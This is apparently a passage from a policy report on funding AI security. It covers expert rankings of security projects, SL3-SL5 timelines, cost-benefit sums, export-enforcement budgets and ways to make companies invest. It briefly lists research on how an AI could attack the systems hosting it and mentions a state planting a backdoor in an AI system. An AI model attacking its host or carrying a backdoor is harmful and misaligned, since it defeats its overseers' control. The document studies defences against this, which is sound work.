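The tests that could settle these disputes would take years, but companies and governments have to set their budgets before then. They can start from the rankings in *AI Security Priorities*. Gekker and colleagues asked experts to rate 68 possible projects, then published the ten most important and the ten most cost-effective.

### How the experts ranked the projects

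The study began with five interviews, which helped to produce a list of 60 ideas. Fourteen people then met at a workshop, seven from industry, four from government and three from civil society. They proposed more projects and marked the importance of each from 1 to 5. Seven other experts estimated how much effort the projects would take, and two researchers counted the serious efforts already under way. The formula for cost-effectiveness combines all three:

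cost-effectiveness = average importance ÷ (average effort × (existing efforts + 1))

The last term favours neglected work. If three groups already work on a problem, a new group's share of the value is a quarter. Effort includes coordination and organisational difficulty as well as money, so the score doesn't measure benefit per dollar.

Gekker and colleagues converted the importance marks, from 1 to 5, into −10, 0, 1, 10 and 100 before averaging them, so one 5 counts as much as ten 4s. In these published lists, AI agents are systems that carry out tasks, such as writing and running software, with little supervision.

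| Rank | Most important | Most cost-effective |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | National deterrence strategy | Shared hub of security resources |
| 2 | Sharing information and incident reports | Specifications for top-level red-teaming |
| 3 | Permission rules for AI agents | Plans for responding to incidents |
| 4 | Confidential computing | Risk management for AI agents |
| 5 | Using AI to write more secure code | Studying how AI could attack the systems that host it |
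| 6 | Public-private partnerships | Sharing information and incident reports |
| 7 | Protocols for auditing AI companies | Technical security standards |
| 8 | Secure weight module | Studying how AI's hacking abilities could affect society |
| 9 | Formal verification | Standard terminology |
| 10 | Risk management for AI agents | Government-supported background checks |

Only information sharing and risk management for AI agents appear on both lists. There is a good case for including auditing too, because it had the second-highest score for cost-effectiveness. It dropped off the published list when Gekker and colleagues merged three similar projects and adjusted the lists to fit.

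### Why the lists differ, and how far to trust them

The two lists differ mainly because the projects vary much more in difficulty and neglect than in importance. Dividing a project's importance score by its cost-effectiveness gives the formula's denominator, which is about 4 for the resource hub, 260 for the deterrence strategy and 2,000 for confidential computing. Deterrence has more than five times the hub's importance score but only about a thirteenth of its cost-effectiveness. One or two people could start a useful website for the hub, whereas a deterrence strategy needs the agreement of the White House, several departments and the intelligence agencies. The cost-effectiveness list is therefore a better guide for a small charity, and the importance list is better for a government.

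The order within each list can depend on a single expert's mark. The published averages and spreads are precise enough to work out some individual marks. Nine of the 14 experts must have marked the deterrence strategy, and four of them gave it a 5. If one of those four had given it a 4, the strategy would have come sixth instead of first. Twelve experts marked the resource hub, and only one gave it a 5. If that expert had given it a 4, the hub's importance score would have fallen from 8.75 to 1.25, and it would have dropped out of the cost-effectiveness top ten.

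The count of existing efforts can also change the order. The researchers had to decide which projects were large enough to include, and they couldn't see confidential work inside companies and governments. All the inputs in this table are invented.

| Area | Importance | Effort | Existing efforts | Score | Score if the researchers missed one hub | Score if no existing weight-module project is serious |
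|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resource hub | 10 | 2 | 0 | 5.0 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Audit protocols | 36 | 4 | 1 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| Secure weight module | 48 | 8 | 3 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 6.0 |

Any of the three areas can come first, although nobody has changed their mind about how important or difficult they are.

The experts agreed more about confidential computing than about deterrence. On the original five-point scale, their marks had a standard deviation of 0.52 for confidential computing, one of the smallest in the study, and 1.12 for deterrence. A funder could reasonably be more confident about ranking confidential computing near the top than about ranking deterrence there. But the panel was small, and its members came largely through the researchers' professional networks, so even close agreement may reflect a shared background.

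Gekker and colleagues disclose that Irregular's services match four of the 18 areas: red-teaming, auditing, partnerships and standards. Three more match the products of Watertight AI, a start-up that one co-author helped to found. However, neither company sells a national deterrence strategy or a free resource hub, and the second list left out auditing, which hid a good result for Irregular. The small number of marks is a bigger reason for caution than the conflicts of interest.

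The ranking also can't settle the argument between the five views, because its 18 areas don't include catching chip smugglers, negotiating a treaty or screening DNA orders. It mostly ranks ways to secure AI systems, for people who have already decided to do that.

### Measures that take years

The formula doesn't account for how long a project takes to develop. Confidential computing has the lowest cost-effectiveness of the 20 projects whose scores appear in the study, but it is also one of the slowest to develop. If everyone starts with the quick projects at the top of the list, slow ones like this may not be ready when companies need them.

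Thiergart and colleagues avoid this by putting the slow work first in their SL5 draft. IAPS adds an argument about cost: building security into a data centre from the outset is simpler and cheaper than adding it later, and companies are building data centres now. The rule for ordering such work is

latest start = date needed − time to prepare

Gekker and colleagues estimate how long AI companies would need to reach each level. The last column assumes a company that wants to be ready by January 2032.

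| Level | Time to prepare | Latest start |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | About one year | January 2031 |
| SL4 | Two to three years | January 2029 to January 2030 |
| SL5 | At least five years, with government help | January 2027 |

On these estimates, a company that wanted SL5 by January 2030 had to start by January 2025. The SL5 Task Force, founded two months later, is aiming for 2028 or 2029, and in 2025 Nevo proposed a national programme lasting two to three years. Either they know of shortcuts or their targets are optimistic. A company can't tell which until someone tries, so it has another reason to start early.

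The formula for the latest start applies only to future threats, so it does not justify delaying SL3 until 2031. Criminals and dishonest employees can already steal weights. A company can start on RAND's SL3 controls now, and each stage gives some protection before the next is finished. A large developer can start work on SL3 and SL5 at the same time because they need mostly different resources. SL3 needs security staff to change existing systems, while the first steps towards SL5 are mainly agreements with builders and chip designers.

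### Paying for an option that may never be used

Nobody knows whether AI companies will need SL5. Future models may turn out less useful to foreign states than people fear, or governments may agree on limits. Nevo and the SL5 Task Force therefore both say they aim to do the slow work now, so that a company can raise its security quickly if it has to.

Suppose, for illustration, that the slow work costs $3 billion and there is a 20 per cent chance that a company will need SL5. If it does, having prepared lets it reach SL5 in six months instead of five years. This prevents $40 billion of harm, after subtracting the cost of finishing the job. The expected benefit is

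20% × $40 billion = $8 billion

The preparation is worth paying for, even though there is an 80 per cent chance that the whole $3 billion will look wasted. It remains worthwhile unless the chance of needing SL5 falls below 7.5 per cent. The harm is by far the hardest of these numbers to estimate, and someone who thinks a state would steal the model anyway should put the harm prevented close to zero.

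A government can risk less money by paying in stages. Nevo suggests starting with a feasibility study, then building small pilot data centres that run finished models, and building full-size ones only if the pilots succeed. The pilots could also protect a model that turns out to be dangerous after training. If intelligence agencies broke into a pilot easily, the government could stop before spending most of the money.

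### What the measures cost

Nevo says full-size SL5 data centres would cost tens of billions of dollars, but doesn't break the figure down. That is a lot for a security programme, but American technology companies were already planning to invest hundreds of billions a year, mostly in AI data centres, when IAPS wrote its report. Public price estimates for SL4 are even harder to find.

The cost of these levels is uncertain because experts disagree about what they require. *Implications of the AI security gap* quotes RAND's finding that some specialists thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state's most important operations. The extra tens of billions would be unnecessary if the first group is right and wasted if the second is.

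Chip enforcement is far cheaper, and its budget is public. The Bureau of Industry and Security requested $303 million for 2026 in its *BIS FY2026 Congressional Budget Submission* (2025), but Congress gave it $235 million. Mondaq's *BIS seeks significant funding increase for FY 2027* reports that the bureau has asked for $450 million for 2027. A bill described in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027* would provide $414.2 million. At the low end of Nevo's estimate, $20 billion would fund the whole bureau for 44 years at the level it requested for 2027.

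The bureau wants to spend much of the increase on enforcement, but accounts of the total differ. Mondaq's *BIS Budget Request (FY2027)* puts it at about $255 million and mentions 40 more export control officers abroad, while Mondaq's *Export Controls Are Entering A New Era* gives $301 million, up from $122 million. The request includes nearly $152 million for 290 agents and 23 support specialists, or almost $500,000 per post, according to Roll Call's *Lutnick urges boost for trade enforcement at BIS* (2026). Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) urged Congress to approve the full increase.

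Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Congress in April that fines would cover the cost of the new agents. Past figures seem to support him. Export enforcement cost $87 million in fiscal year 2025 and brought in about $278 million in penalties, forfeitures and restitution, according to The Hans India's *US vows tougher export control enforcement*. But much of the penalty money comes from a few large settlements over chipmaking machines and design software, such as $252 million from Applied Materials in early 2026 and $95 million from Cadence Design Systems. A shell company that smuggles AI chips may have no money left to pay a fine by the time investigators find it.

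Fines are also a poor measure of success, since an agency that deterred everyone would collect none. The better argument for more agents is that investigators have more leads than they can follow. Congress should still ask how the bureau would use them. GAO, Congress's audit agency, found that the bureau's funding roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024 but that it had no long-term workforce plan.

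Public research money could go to technologies that companies are slow to develop. IAPS considers defences against advanced attacks by states underfunded, and recommends that DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, add two programme managers, one for the security of AI hardware and one for its supply chain. Their salaries would cost very little, and they would choose which research DARPA funds in these areas. Nevo wants DARPA and the National Science Foundation to support new hardware protections at least until a prototype works under realistic conditions, because many inventions never get from the laboratory to a commercial chip.

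### Why companies spend too little

In the example of the $3 billion option, the harm prevented was worth $40 billion. Suppose only $10 billion of this would fall on the company, in lost sales and lost advantage over competitors. The rest would fall on people attacked with the help of the stolen model and on other companies that lost customers to the thief. The company's expected benefit is then 20 per cent of $10 billion, or $2 billion, so it would rationally refuse to spend $3 billion, even though the expected benefit to everyone together is $8 billion.

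Nevo gives the example of a foreign state that plants a backdoor in an AI system and saves it for a war years later. The company's profits stay the same for as long as there is peace. Each level of security is also more expensive than the one before, as Gekker and colleagues point out, so the last and most expensive protections mostly benefit people outside the company.

Competition makes this worse. A developer that isolates its researchers' computers may release its next model months late, and customers can move to a competitor that hasn't isolated its own. Each company might accept the delay if the others did too, but none wants to go first.

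### Who should pay

A subsidy is the most direct remedy. In the example, a government would need to contribute a little over $1 billion to make the option worthwhile for the company. The main danger is that taxpayers would pay for things a rich company would have bought anyway. Nevo proposes to reduce this problem for the largest projects by having the government own the data centres and run them in partnership with companies, as it does with the Department of Energy's national laboratories. Such partnerships need stable funding, because reaching SL5 would take longer than one presidential term.

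A mandate deals better with competition, since every developer in the country has to accept the same costs and delays. It would suit SL3, for which companies have a detailed list of controls and could comply within about a year, but not yet SL5, which requires chips that nobody sells. There are precedents in the nuclear, chemical and health-care industries, and RAND has studied how they enforce their security standards. But developers abroad would be exempt unless their own governments adopted similar rules.

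Liability would make companies pay for the harm that follows a theft. If the company in the example had to cover the other $30 billion, its expected benefit would rise from $2 billion to $8 billion, and it would buy the option without a subsidy. In practice, the victims would have to discover the theft and show that it caused their loss, which could be impossible if a state used the model in secret. The damage might also exceed what the company could pay. Worse, a company that feared lawsuits might choose to search less thoroughly for intruders. Gekker and colleagues mention safe-harbour rules, which protect companies from some claims if they can prove they followed good security practice. These rules would reward companies for letting auditors in, but only if the auditors had a good standard to check against.

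Governments could also refuse to buy AI services from companies below a certain security level. IAPS expects a data centre standard to make such conditions possible, and to help insurers and investors compare companies. Procurement conditions may need less new law than a mandate, but they influence a developer only as much as it wants the contract. If they cover only the systems that serve the government, a developer could move one copy of its model to a secure building and leave the others easier to steal.

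These four remedies suit different parts of the problem. A mandate for SL3 would raise minimum security quickly at the companies' expense, while public money would go to SL5 research and pilots that no company has enough reason to fund alone. Government contracts could then give the first secure data centres a customer. Liability is the least reliable of the four against espionage, because it depends on someone noticing and tracing the theft.

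### What each view would fund first

Supporters of the five views disagree less about what to fund first than about which threat matters most. The clearest overlap is chips with well-protected keys, which confidential computing and location checks both need. These chips could also help states verify an agreement, and even Gomes, who defends open weights, wants chips that enforce some rules. Research on such chips is therefore a good early investment for someone who can't decide between the views.

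Information sharing also has broad support, and companies can start it much sooner. Reports of attempted thefts help other developers look for the same attackers, and hospitals benefit in the same way from reports of attacks on other hospitals. The second view's main project, separating research teams, has less support because it slows research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues call separation the central principle for protecting ideas, and propose five levels of protection so that a developer can reserve the strictest separation for its most valuable methods.

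The last two measures in the table are not first priorities under any other view, but they don't conflict with the other measures, and they would still be useful if every attempt at exclusion failed.

| View | Would fund first | Other views that support it |
|---|---|---|
| Protect model weights | SL3 controls at every leading developer | Research knowledge |
| Protect model weights | Research on chips with protected keys and memory | Chips; agreements; some supporters of preparedness |
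| Protect research knowledge, access and outputs | Staff vetting and separation of research projects | Model weights, mainly for vetting |
| Protect research knowledge, access and outputs | Sharing information on attacks and copying | Model weights; preparedness |
| Control chips | More export enforcement agents and inspectors | Agreements |
| Control chips | Location checks on exported chips | Agreements |
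| Agreements or threats between states | A US strategy for deterring theft and sabotage | Model weights; research knowledge |
| Agreements or threats between states | Chip records and methods of inspection | Chips |
| Prepare for wide access | Security tests and repairs for hospitals, schools and utilities | None as a first priority |
| Prepare for wide access | DNA screening, disease monitoring and other biological defences | None as a first priority |
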